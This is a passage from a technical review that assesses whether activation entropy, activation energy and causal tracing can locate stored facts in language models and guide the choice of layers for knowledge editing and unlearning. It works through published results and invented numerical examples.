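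A behavior as broad as truthfulness may be easier to steer from many places than a single fact is, so the result may not hold for single facts. Edits to facts still need to be compared with edits made elsewhere in the network. If someone selects layer 9 by its activation entropy and then reports that ROME succeeds there 97% of the time, that success is not evidence that entropy is a useful guide, because in GPT-J ROME does about as well at almost any layer.

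### One good layer for many facts

More recently, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested how much an editor loses by using the same layer for every fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, they applied a variant of ROME to GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. For every fact in five datasets, they tried all the layers and recorded the best one. They then compared these results with those from the best single layer for the whole dataset, which they call a golden layer. Their main measure was the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicted correctly.

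On ZSRE and CounterFact, the golden layer came within 0.024 of the best layer for each fact in all three models. On WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, the gap reached 0.064 in GPT-2 XL and 0.076 in Gemma3-12B. Even these gaps probably overstate the benefit of choosing a layer separately for each fact, because the best of dozens of attempts is partly luck and an editor could not know in advance which layer would be best.

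A golden layer need not be where the model stores its facts. Edits to several layers often worked almost equally well, and the best layer changed with the dataset. In Gemma3-12B it ranged from layer 13 to layer 35, but in GPT-2 XL only from 15 to 19. Using a different dataset to choose the layer lowered the score by only about 0.018 on average. The best layer also depended on the metric. In GPT-2 XL, edits to the last layer did the least harm to unrelated answers, probably because they have very little effect.

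Datta and colleagues also compared tracing with choosing layers at random. The table gives an overall ZSRE score that combines success on the edited prompt, paraphrases, unrelated questions and questions that require reasoning from the new fact. The random column averages the scores for three randomly chosen layers. The last column shows their own method, Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA).

| Model | Random | Causal tracing | LGA |
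|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

Choosing layers by tracing worked better than choosing them at random in every model. This is consistent with the results for GPT-J, because an average trace can identify a good region of the network without showing which layer is best for each fact. Three random layers are also a weak baseline, since a single very late layer could pull down their average. A fairer comparison would be a fixed rule such as "edit the layer a third of the way up", which needs no measurements.

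LGA works with gradients, which show how the model's loss would respond to small changes in the weights. For each prompt in a small sample, it calculates one gradient for the old answer and one for the new answer, and it scores layer L by

score(L) = Σ g_L(old) · g_L(new)

The sum runs over the prompts, and the dot product is large when both gradients are large and point in similar directions. LGA discards layers with outlying scores and picks the highest-scoring layer that remains. On GPT-2 XL, it ran about 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. It usually beat tracing, and its overall score on GPT-2 XL was about 2% higher on average across datasets and editing methods. Tracing sometimes did better. With the editing method EMMET on WikiBio, for example, tracing scored 0.692 and LGA scored 0.671.

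The theoretical argument for LGA is weaker than its results. Datta and colleagues show that a high score guarantees a gradient of at least a certain size for the new answer, and that a large gradient means a small weight change can make the model give the new answer. But if this is why LGA works, the size of the new answer's gradient would be a more direct measure. They tested this simpler rule on WikiBio. Including the old answer, as LGA does, helped only in GPT-2 XL, where LGA scored 0.733 and the simpler rule 0.494, while the two had identical scores in LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B.

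LGA uses answers, so it is not an unsupervised heuristic. An unsupervised heuristic would still have to outperform it in editing, where the new answer is always available and gradients take little compute.

### Agreement across layers in diffusion models

The results for masked diffusion models may look like a partial exception. Park and Jo moved a window of four edited layers up through each model and measured how often the edits succeeded at each position. The rank correlation between edit success and the average trace was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early-to-middle layers, while edits kept working over a much wider range of layers.

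The figure of 0.98 for LLaDA and the correlation of −0.13 for GPT-J measure different things, so they do not conflict. The data points in LLaDA were windows of layers, each averaged over many facts, while those in GPT-J were individual facts at one layer. The LLaDA result shows that both curves are high in the same part of the network, but not whether a fact traced to a later layer needs to be edited at a later layer. Park and Jo did the tracing and the editing on different datasets, so they could not have compared the two fact by fact.

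Tracing did better at predicting which token to edit. In both LLaDA and Dream, edits were most successful at the last token of the subject, where the early tracing effect also appeared. This did not hold in DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, where the trace peaked at the first subject token but edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last subject token and 62% at the first.

### Evidence for choosing layers fact by fact

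The best recent case for choosing layers separately for each fact comes from long sequences of edits, where damage accumulates. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that used the gradients for each new fact to select half of the available layers for editing. A second network produced the weight changes. The training rewarded selections that did better than editing all the layers.

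One experiment compared HiEdit with two variants of it that select layers at random, and with RLEdit, an earlier method that edits every available layer. Each method made 8,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B on ZSRE. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Edited prompts | Unrelated questions | Earliest edits retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiEdit | 82.1 | 48.4 | 75.2 |
| Random layers during editing only | 81.0 | 30.3 | 69.7 |
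| Random layers during training and editing | 80.1 | 33.6 | 68.0 |
| RLEdit, all layers | 81.4 | 42.7 | 70.7 |

The choice of layers hardly affected success on the edited prompts, but it greatly affected answers to unrelated questions. This is an important qualification to the GPT-J results, which rest mainly on the rewrite score. If editing any of many layers can produce the new answer, the best reason to prefer one is that editing it does less damage to unrelated answers.

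It is less clear that the layers need to vary from fact to fact. HiEdit chose layer 13 in over 88% of 2,000 samples. It seemed to choose layers 20 and 24 more often for facts about music and layers 14 and 15 more often for facts about diseases, but only 32 samples were used to observe this. HiEdit was not compared with a fixed set of the layers it chose most often. Random selection is a poor substitute for that comparison because it regularly edits layers that may be bad for every fact. HiEdit's advantage could therefore come mostly from having learned which layers are generally safe to edit.

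### Confounding by depth

Any statistic that takes one value per layer can correlate strongly with edit success just because both change gradually with depth, as noted earlier for smoothed traces.

In a hypothetical 32-layer model, some statistic might fall by the same amount at each layer while edit success falls slowly at first and then faster, following 1 − (layer/32)². The correlation between the two curves is 0.97, and their rank correlation is exactly 1, even though neither curve contains any information about a particular fact. Any other quantity that fell steadily with depth, such as the number of layers remaining, would correlate equally well with edit success.

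Adding individual facts does not help if the analysis pools the layers. The next table gives invented values for three facts at two layers.

| Fact | Statistic, layer 5 | Edit success, layer 5 | Statistic, layer 25 | Edit success, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Space Needle | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Colosseum | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The correlation is 0.99 over all six pairs of values, but zero within layer 5 and within layer 25. The statistic distinguishes early layers from late ones, which an editor could already tell apart, but not one fact from another. A test of localization therefore has to compare facts within the same layer, as Hase and colleagues did.

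Even that comparison can mislead. Suppose the model is very sure of some facts, and that these facts have strong traces and resist editing at every layer. Within each layer, stronger traces would then go with worse edits, even if the trace correctly identified the best layer for every fact. This might partly explain the −0.13 at layer 6. The remedy is to subtract each fact's average over the layers and each layer's average over the facts, then test whether the remaining variation in the statistic predicts the remaining variation in edit success. The measure of success must also vary enough between edits, so paraphrase scores or damage to other facts are better choices than a rewrite score near 100%.

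A statistic that fails this test could still be useful for choosing one layer in a new model. To show that, researchers would need to test it on many models, including some whose best layers lie at different relative depths, and find that it predicts the best layer better than a rule that always picks the same relative depth. The golden-layer experiments used three models, which is too few to tell.

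### What the mismatch leaves open

A fact can have a precise location and still be easy to override from somewhere else. In the invented 28-layer model described earlier, a single neuron in layer 5 stored the Eiffel Tower fact, but an edit at layer 20 still changed the answer. These results therefore don't show that facts have no location.

Measurement problems could also weaken the correlation between tracing results and edit success, even if storage does affect editing. Rewording the prompt can move a trace's peak by several layers, and the rewrite score barely varies between most layers. The GPT-J experiments establish that tracing, as researchers now do it, is a poor guide to the layer where a standard edit will succeed, but not what the weights of any layer contain.

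Whether edits succeed is therefore weak evidence for or against an unsupervised heuristic. In the invented model, a heuristic that picked layer 5 would be right about where the fact is stored, yet edits there might do no better than edits at layer 20. If it picked layer 20 instead, edits would succeed even though it was wrong about storage. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart with editing experiments alone. They need a network in which they already know which weights hold the fact.

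## Activation entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a total is divided among its parts. It takes little compute, and a low value could be a sign of localization, since the few places with most of the activity may also hold most of the knowledge. But researchers use the name "activation entropy" for three quantities that divide up different totals, so a low value means something different for each.

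### Three definitions

*Neuron entropy* describes one MLP layer. Take the size of each neuron's activation, ignoring its sign, and divide it by the sum over the layer, so that the shares p₁, p₂ and so on add up to 1. Then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a layer has four neurons with shares (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). The first neuron contributes about 0.04 bits to the entropy and each of the others about 0.07, for a total of about 0.24 bits. Four equally active neurons give 2 bits, the maximum.

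Suppose the first neuron's output vector favors "Paris" and the third's favors "Rome". If the activity moves from the first neuron to the third, the model's answer may change, but the entropy is still 0.24 bits. Entropy measures only how concentrated the activity is, so it can be low even when the one active neuron is responding to a comma.

*Matrix entropy* describes a set of hidden states, which are residual-stream vectors taken from the same layer. With the vectors as the rows of a matrix Z,

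K = ZZᵀ / tr(ZZᵀ)

S₂ = −log₂ tr(K²)

The matrix ZZᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of vectors, and the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Each eigenvalue of K is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one direction, and tr(K²) is the sum of the squared shares. S₂ is 1 bit for two vectors of equal length at right angles, which have shares of ½ and ½, and 0 for two parallel vectors, which have a single share of 1. Some studies apply the Shannon formula to the same shares instead. Rotating all the vectors together leaves both entropies unchanged, even though later layers would compute something quite different from the rotated vectors.

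*Category entropy* measures how evenly a single neuron fires across categories of text, such as languages. A researcher measures how often the neuron fires on text from each category, converts these rates into shares, and computes the entropy of the shares. A neuron that fires on 60% of French tokens and 1% of English, German and Spanish tokens has shares of about 0.95, 0.016, 0.016 and 0.016, which give 0.35 bits. A neuron that fires equally often in all four languages scores 2 bits. A low value means the neuron is selective, and researchers use this measure to look for language-specific neurons. Unlike neuron entropy and matrix entropy, it requires text with category labels, though not the answers to any questions.

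### The dip in the middle layers

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin et al., 2025) measured matrix entropy at every layer of several models as they processed Wikipedia text. In Pythia, which predicts each token from the ones before it, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. The dip deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger versions of the model. In BERT, which uses the context on both sides of each token, entropy stayed high throughout. Mamba, which uses a running state instead of attention, had a flatter curve than Pythia.

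The researchers also used the hidden states from each layer as inputs to 32 text tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer, with average gains of 2% to 16%. The best layer was often near the middle. In Pythia-410M, layers with lower entropy tended to do better.

Compression therefore correlates with better task performance, but the tasks included sorting product reviews, grouping scientific papers by subject, finding duplicate forum questions and judging whether two sentences have similar meanings. These can all be done from the text provided, so they don't test whether the model can recall a fact that the text leaves out. The correlation was also measured across the layers of one model, so depth can confound it. Intermediate layers also did better than the last layer in BERT and Mamba, which don't have a dip like Pythia's, so useful middle layers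 don't require a deep dip.

Other experiments in the same study suggest that the dip has little to do with facts. When Skean and colleagues replaced more of a passage's tokens with repeats of its other tokens, entropy in the middle layers fell further. A passage that begins "Mint records Mint Mint Mint gold dollars" is more redundant than the original but requires no more stored knowledge. The researchers also found a dip in an image model trained to predict patches of a picture one after another, and they attribute the dip to this kind of training.

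Further entropy measurements at several points inside each layer showed only mild compression in the outputs of attention and the MLP. The marked drop came after the model added these outputs to the residual stream. This makes it harder to use the dip to choose an MLP layer, because a low value at layer 12 may come from what earlier layers added to the stream.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds that, in six models, the hidden state of the token that marks the start of the text becomes enormous at the same time as the entropy falls. It concludes that these "massive activations" are the main cause of the compression.

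An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 tokens have hidden states of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Their matrix entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Now add a starting token whose hidden state has length 100 and is at right angles to the rest. Its squared length is 10,000, so

tr(K²) = (10,000² + 100) / 10,100² ≈ 0.980

and the entropy drops to 0.03 bits. The other 100 hidden states are exactly as they were, along with any information about facts that they carry. Before interpreting a dip, a researcher should therefore at least recalculate it without the starting token.

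It isn't settled whether low or high entropy indicates a useful layer. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) studies hidden states for speculative decoding, a technique for generating text faster, and looks for layers with high matrix entropy. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first layer also had high entropy, so the paper required the chosen layer to be past the middle of the network, where entropy peaked around layer 27. Both preferences may be reasonable for their own purposes, but neither comes from a test of where the model stores facts.

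### From compressed states to concentrated facts

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) interpret low matrix entropy as "identifying where factual content is most geometrically concentrated". They present this as an interpretation of Skean and colleagues' measure, but that study did not test factual recall. Low entropy means that hidden states share a few dominant directions, but those directions could represent a topic, a sentence pattern or the starting token rather than a fact.

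Peleg and colleagues mainly tested whether a model knows about a subject. They took 96 questions about Harry Potter and made a second version of each with invented names, so that "Harry Potter" became "Alex Ryden" and "Hogwarts" became "Crystal Academy". For each pair, they averaged each version's hidden states over its tokens and subtracted the invented version's average from the original's. They did the same with 100 questions about fictitious authors from the TOFU benchmark, whom no model could have read about in training. They reasoned that if a model knows a subject, the differences should point in similar directions and have low entropy.

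The results matched this prediction in all ten models tested. In LLaMA-3-8B, the entropy of the differences was 3.76 bits for Harry Potter and 4.58 bits for the invented authors. The average gap across models was 0.80 bits, compared with 0.12 bits for the original hidden states. Subtracting a matched prompt evidently removes much of what the questions share for reasons unrelated to the subject, which makes this measure an improvement on plain matrix entropy.

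But the two sets of questions differ in the variety of their names as well as in whether the model knows the answers. The Harry Potter questions come from a single fictional world with recurring characters, so the same few names keep changing. TOFU has 4,000 questions about 200 authors, and a random sample of 100 questions would cover about 80 of the authors. Changing 80 different names would probably produce more scattered differences even in a model that knew every author well. Peleg and colleagues also tested Star Wars and a second set of Harry Potter questions, but they compared both with the same TOFU questions, so the problem remains. A better comparison would pair Harry Potter with an invented world that also has recurring characters, or pair TOFU with many real authors.

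The size of the effect is uncertain too. The best-performing measure, which compares the average differences from ten batches of questions, separated known from unknown subjects by 21.5 standard deviations in the main results, but by only 0.49 in a check of batch sizes on nine models that also used ten batches. The texts also included the answers to the questions, so the method as tested isn't an unsupervised heuristic.

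Known and unknown subjects differed most at about 80% to 88% of the model's depth, well past the middle, so the results don't support reading the mid-layer dip as the place where facts are concentrated. For the unlearning experiments, the paper's main text describes choosing the layer with the lowest entropy, while its appendix describes choosing the one where the batch averages were most scattered. Neither choice was tested by intervening at the selected layer, which would be needed to show that recall depends on it.

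Those experiments tested whether the statistics could predict if someone could recover knowledge after unlearning. Across 44 or 45 models, more scatter correlated with less recovery under one kind of attack (rank correlation −0.51), while higher entropy correlated with more recovery under another (+0.48). Peleg and colleagues suggest that the attacks exploit the hidden states in different ways, but say they have not tested this explanation. An auditor therefore can't determine from a single entropy value whether unlearning worked, let alone which weights still hold the knowledge.

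### Knowledge entropy during training

Kim and colleagues calculate the neuron entropy within each layer from their averages of neuron activity, then add the layers' entropies to get a single number for the whole model. They call this number knowledge entropy.

Knowledge entropy is computed from activations averaged across passages, so it can't show whether individual facts have a precise location. In a layer of four neurons, for example, each neuron might store one fact and fire only for that fact. Every passage about one of the facts would then have a neuron entropy of 0. But if the passages covered the four facts equally, the neurons' average activations would be equal, and the knowledge entropy would be 2 bits, the same maximum value it would have if all four neurons took part equally in every fact.

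The researchers tracked knowledge entropy during the training of OLMo, a family of models whose developers release checkpoints from throughout training. Entropy declined steadily in the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It fell in every layer, and most in the last. The result was similar when they measured entropy on biomedical abstracts or general web text instead of the training data.

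The overall decline is small in absolute terms. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the plotted values range from about 143.3 to 143.9 nats. The model has 16 layers with 8,192 neurons each, so the maximum is 16 × ln 8,192, or about 144.2. Falling from the top of the plotted range to the bottom is like going from about 8,050 equally active neurons per layer to about 7,760. Even at the end of training, average activity is spread over nearly all the neurons.

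Kim and colleagues then trained checkpoints from different stages on new text, mostly biomedical abstracts, mixed with paragraphs about fictional entities. Later checkpoints learned less and forgot more. With the standard settings, a checkpoint from step 118,000 scored 25.2% on learning the fictional facts, and the final one scored 18.8%. The drop in performance on six existing benchmarks grew from 10.5% to 19.5%. Across checkpoints, knowledge entropy correlated with learning at 0.94 and with forgetting at −0.96.

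Training time can confound these correlations, just as depth can confound comparisons between layers. The results also depended on the learning rate. At a quarter of the standard rate, the final checkpoint learned slightly more than the early one (22.6% against 21.6%), although its knowledge entropy was just as low as before. Forgetting still increased, from 2.4% to 7.3%.

Better evidence comes from an intervention by Kim and colleagues. During training, the update to a neuron's output vector is proportional to the neuron's activation, so a neuron with an activation of 0.5 changes ten times as much as one with 0.05, other things being equal. They suspected that further training of later checkpoints therefore keeps overwriting the same active neurons. To test this, they took the less active half of the neurons in each layer of the final checkpoint and scaled up their key weights, which raised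 their activations. Raising the activations to the layer's average or higher generally improved both learning of new knowledge and retention of old knowledge, while making these neurons even less active made both worse.

This gives limited support to the idea that the spread of activity affects learning. The altered model still did worse than an earlier checkpoint with similar knowledge entropy, and the same treatment harmed the final performance of early and middle checkpoints. The scaling also changes the model's outputs and how fast particular neurons learn, so the benefit need not depend on what those neurons already store. Knowledge entropy describes how broadly a whole model accesses its neurons and doesn't identify where a fact is stored.

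### Choosing layers by their dependence on input and output

Entropy examines the activations at one layer in isolation. LOKI, an editing method that Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026), in *LOKI*, introduced, compares each layer with the model's input and output instead. It gives layer l the score

score(l) = λ_y · HSIC(activations at l, final output) − λ_x · HSIC(input, activations at l)

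The final output is the output of the last MLP layer, and the researcher sets the two λ weights. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) measures statistical dependence, and is high when samples that resemble each other in one set of vectors also resemble each other in a second set. The rationale for the score is that a layer that depends strongly on the output and weakly on the input has kept the important information and discarded the noise. LOKI edits the highest-scoring layers, which can differ from fact to fact.

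Measuring dependence requires several samples, but an edit concerns only one fact. LOKI creates the samples by placing different generated texts, typically five, before the same prompt. If the similarity measure uses only distances between samples, as the usual Gaussian kernel does, anything a layer adds equally to every sample has no effect on the HSIC score. The score therefore largely reflects how a layer responds to unrelated text placed before the fact.

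The score is also likely to favor late layers whatever the fact is. Their activations have passed through most of the network, which tends to weaken their dependence on the input, and little computation separates them from the output. In 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LOKI mostly chose late layers and sometimes middle-to-late ones, whereas causal traces of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B peaked at layer 4.

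Eskandar and colleagues tested the rule by replacing it with a fixed choice of layers 4 to 8, the layers used for this model by AlphaEdit, an extension of MEMIT designed to protect existing knowledge. The table shows the average of three scores after 1,000 edits on ZSRE: success on the edited prompts, success on paraphrases, and preservation of unrelated answers. LOKI's projection restricts each change to directions that the weight matrix does not currently use.

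| Editing method | Layers 4–8 for every fact | Layers chosen by LOKI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| LOKI without its projection | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| LOKI with its projection | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The rule helped in all three cases, and the AlphaEdit result shows that the benefit doesn't depend on the rest of LOKI. But the benefit appeared only in long sequences of edits. After 100 edits, AlphaEdit scored 0.90 with its usual layers and 0.89 with LOKI's.

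These comparisons replace a fixed set of early layers with a variable set of mostly late ones, and in the experiments with LOKI itself, they also reduce the number of edited layers from five to three. Eskandar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that middle-to-late layers are the best ones to edit in some models, so a fixed set of late layers is the obvious control. They did not test that control or a random choice among late layers. The gain could therefore come entirely from moving edits to a better region, and the ablations do not show that the score identifies anything about a particular fact.

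A criterion that uses the desired answer led to a different depth. In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's internal representation of an entity and measured how much this raised the probability of the desired answer. Intermediate layers of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B worked best. This is another sign that the best layer depends on the edit as well as the fact, though it doesn't refute LOKI's rule, because the models and the type of edit differ from LOKI's.

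### From language neurons to facts

Category entropy avoids one weakness of the other two measures because it accounts for which kind of text makes a neuron fire. The appropriate test is to ablate the neurons selected for French and compare how much the model's performance drops on French and on other languages. The test should also ablate an equal number of random neurons from the same layers for comparison, since some layers are more sensitive to damage than others. If ablating the selected neurons reduced performance only on French, they would matter specifically for French.

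Even a result this clear would provide little evidence about where facts are stored. A neuron can be necessary for producing French without storing anything about the world. After the ablation, a model might no longer complete a French sentence about the Eiffel Tower but still answer "Paris" in English. In that case, the ablation removed a way of expressing the fact but not the fact itself.

There is also much less data for each fact than for each language. A researcher can measure a neuron's firing rate in French on millions of tokens, but may have only ten prompts for each of 1,000 subjects. Suppose a neuron fires at random on one prompt in 10,000. It has about a 37% chance of firing exactly once across all 10,000 prompts, which would give it a category entropy of 0, the same as a neuron that responds only to one subject. A minimum firing rate would exclude such neurons, but it could also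 exclude neurons that really do respond to a single rare subject.

With enough prompts, the method could find neurons that respond to one subject, like the Obama neuron that Yona and colleagues found with a different ranking. Separating the facts about that subject is harder. A left-to-right model processes the subject before the relation, so its neurons have the same activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's location, height or designer. If the MLP layers retrieve all these facts at that token, as the tracing and recall studies suggest, entropy calculated from the activations there cannot distinguish between the facts.

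## Activation energy

A layer's *energy* is the sum of its squared activations. If every neuron in the layer fires twice as strongly, the energy quadruples, but the neuron entropy stays the same. Researchers who use energy for localization assume that whatever responds most strongly to a prompt holds the knowledge needed to answer it. The key-value description of MLP layers makes this plausible, since a neuron fires strongly when its key matches the input. However, the key may match something unrelated to the fact, such as the start of a sentence.

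### Energy of a layer, a neuron and a task

*Layer energy* is Σ aᵢ², where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in an MLP layer. Some methods use its square root, the norm, which ranks layers in the same order for a single prompt.

*Neuron energy* is |aᵢ| · ‖vᵢ‖, the neuron's absolute activation times the length of its output vector. This equals the length of the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron with an activation of 4 and an output vector of length 0.5 has a neuron energy of 2, while one with an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 5 has a neuron energy of 5. The second neuron changes the residual stream more, but it contributes only 1 to the layer energy, compared with 16 for the first. If two neurons fire equally strongly and have opposite output vectors, the layer energy is high but their outputs cancel.

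*Task energy* is the norm of a component that the researcher has linked to a task, such as the part of an activation that lies along certain directions or the weight change from training on the task. Isolating the component usually requires examples of the task, so measuring task energy takes more information than measuring the other two kinds.

### Two layer-selection rules from 2026

MOSE, the editing method that *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* introduces, multiplies a weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix. This turns the layer's outputs in a new direction without changing their length. Its developers believe that different facts reside in different layers. They therefore choose layers separately for each fact, as the earlier editor in *WilKE* (2024) does. Finding the layer with the largest activation norm, as described earlier, is only their first step,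 and a second criterion makes the final choice. For one fact, in the notation used for ROME, it selects the layer with the lowest

score = ‖v* − Wk‖ / (‖W‖ · ‖k‖)

This takes the published formula's division by an activation vector to mean division by the vector's norm. The numerator is the distance the edit has to move the layer's output. In the denominator, ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W and ‖k‖ is the activation norm, so their product is the largest norm the layer's output could have for activations of that size. High energy lowers the score, but the layer with the highest energy doesn't always have the lowest score. Suppose ‖W‖ is 2 in two layers. One has an activation norm of 10 and needs a change of 6, so its score is 0.3. The other has an activation norm of 5 and needs a change of 2, so its score is 0.2 and it is chosen, even though it has a quarter of the energy.

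The complete rule is not an unsupervised heuristic, because v* depends on the new answer. It may also take a lot of compute, since each layer compared needs its own target.

After 4,000 successive edits to LLaMA3-8B on CounterFact, MOSE succeeded on 98.9% of the edited prompts and AlphaEdit on 90.2%, but this compares whole methods. An ablation on the same model and dataset varied only the layers. Editing the selected layer with its two neighbors worked best, followed by editing the selected layer alone, then ROME's preset layer. Comparing the two single-layer conditions separates the effect of the selection rule from that of the orthogonal update, though in only one model. It doesn't show how much activation energy contributes to the rule, because the developers never tested the largest-norm criterion alone or removed the activation norm from the final score.

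The developers conclude from the ablation that knowledge is spread across layers. A simpler explanation is that ROME's preset layer is a poor choice for this model. A comparison with the best fixed layer would have distinguished the two explanations. Datta and colleagues' golden-layer results make the simpler one more likely.

Editing a layer can also raise its energy. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) inserted 10,000 facts into a model and then measured each layer's activation norm on 30,000 Wikipedia examples. The edited layers had a much larger share of the total norm than their neighbors, and some had the largest share in the network. These layers do hold new facts, but their norms rose on general text, not just on prompts about those facts, so the increase shows that the layers changed without identifying what they store. An additive editor that chose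 layers by norm could therefore keep choosing layers whose norms it had already raised. MOSE is less prone to this problem because its updates preserve the norm of the edited layer's outputs.

The second rule comes from unlearning. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *QR-Erase*, fine-tune a model on the material to be forgotten, using small trainable additions to its weights. For each layer, they take the resulting weight change T, remove the directions it shares with material to be kept, and subtract the rest from the model. They extract the directions with QR decomposition, a faster alternative to singular value decomposition (SVD). The layer-localized version does this only in layers where

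‖T_l‖ / Σ ‖T_j‖ ≥ 1/L

Here ‖T‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and L is the number of candidate layers. The rule keeps every layer with at least average task energy, so it always keeps at least one, even if the energy is spread almost evenly. The result depends on whether energy means the norm or its square. For example, if four layers have norms of 5, 3, 2 and 1, the average is 2.75, and the rule keeps the first two. The squared norms are 25, 9, 4 and 1, with an average of 9.75, so the rule would keep only the first.

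Lizzo and Heck ran the method with and without this rule, using both QR and SVD. In the table, lower accuracy means more forgetting. Forget quality is a p-value from a comparison with a model trained only on the material to be kept, and they count values above 0.1 as success.

| Material to forget | Measure | QR, all layers | QR, selected layers | SVD, all layers | SVD, selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
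| Arithmetic (Llama-3-70B) | Accuracy | 0.813 | 0.203 | 0.828 | 0.201 |
| Facts about fictitious authors (TOFU) | Forget quality | 0.243 | 0.279 | 0.257 | 0.281 |
| Individual recordings (Qwen3-Omni) | Accuracy | 52.5% | 15.7% | 53.1% | 16.5% |
| Whole speakers (HuBERT) | Accuracy | 11.4% | 11.3% | 11.8% | 10.9% |

This is a cleaner ablation than the one for MOSE because only the layers change. The effect on arithmetic is large, and accuracy on a related mathematics benchmark barely changed. But the rule made little difference for facts. All four versions had already passed the test on TOFU, and a rise in a p-value from 0.243 to 0.279 is weak evidence of better forgetting.

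It is also odd that subtracting less from the model made it forget more. Lizzo and Heck suggest that arithmetic and mathematics only partly overlap in their layers, which could explain why mathematics survived but not why arithmetic accuracy fell by a further 61 points. Perhaps the changes to low-energy layers were counteracting the others, or perhaps changing any smaller set of layers would have worked as well. The researchers tested neither the same number of random layers nor the layers with the least energy, so they can't tell which explanation is right. Even a positive result would only show where fine-tuning changes the weights most, which may not be where the original training stored the knowledge.

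### Large vectors that leave the answer alone

A vector's length does not determine its effect on the prediction. Suppose the final scores for "Paris", "Rome" and "London" are 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. A neuron then adds a vector of length 10, whose energy (squared length) is 100, in a direction that raises every token's score by 10. The scores become 12, 11 and 10, but the probabilities stay the same, because the model computes them by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, and every exponential and the total are now e¹⁰ times as large.

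If another neuron instead adds a vector of length 2 that raises the score of "Rome" by 2 and leaves the others unchanged, its energy is only 4. But the scores are then 2, 3 and 0, which makes "Rome" the most likely, with a probability of 70.5%.

In a real model the first vector would have some effect, because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before it calculates the scores. Suppose the stream and the new vector each have a length of 10 and are at right angles. Their combined length is 14.1, so rescaling shrinks the earlier contributions by a factor of 1.41. The gaps between the scores fall from 1 to 0.71, and the probability of "Paris" drops from 66.5% to 57.6%, though it remains the top answer.

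*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) identifies neurons that work this way in the last layer of models including GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B. The paper calls them entropy neurons, after the entropy of the model's predictions, which is unrelated to the activation entropies above. These neurons have unusually long output vectors, but these point almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.

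To test the mechanism, the researchers fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in the model's loss, first normally and then with the rescaling factor held constant. For 100 random neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the factor held constant, so most of their influence must come from rescaling.

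These neurons also complicate ablation, the usual check on a localization. Ablating one would change the probability of the right answer to many questions, so a researcher who tested only a few facts could wrongly conclude that the neuron stores them. The test should include unrelated facts as a control and record both the probability of the right answer and whether the top answer changes.

### Massive activations

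The massive activations that can lower a layer's matrix entropy have even less to do with particular facts. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports up to four massive activations among the roughly 40,000 values in LLaMA2-7B's residual stream for a short text. The largest was about 2,000, and the median magnitude was 0.2. The listed magnitudes imply that these four values supply more than 95% of the total energy. The massive activations always appeared in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first period or line break.

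Sun and colleagues then changed these values at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text and cut its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did no harm. But replacing each massive activation with its average over other texts left accuracy at 69%. The model's performance therefore depends on these values being present, but not on their varying with the input. They act as a nearly constant bias, which later attention layers use.

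Ablation can appear to confirm an energy score's localization even when the localization is wrong. The score selects the massive activations, and zeroing them makes the model fail on a question about the Eiffel Tower, but it would make the model fail on any other question too. Replacing activations with their average avoids this error because it removes only what varies between inputs. Average energy is the squared mean plus the variance, and for the largest value in LLaMA2-7B (about 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141), the variance makes up just 0.3% of the total.

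The importance of these values also differs between models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury et al., 2025) repeated the interventions on a wider range of models and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity from 7.26 to over 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. The paper found no clear way to tell in advance whether zeroing them would be harmful, so large energy does not reliably indicate even general importance.

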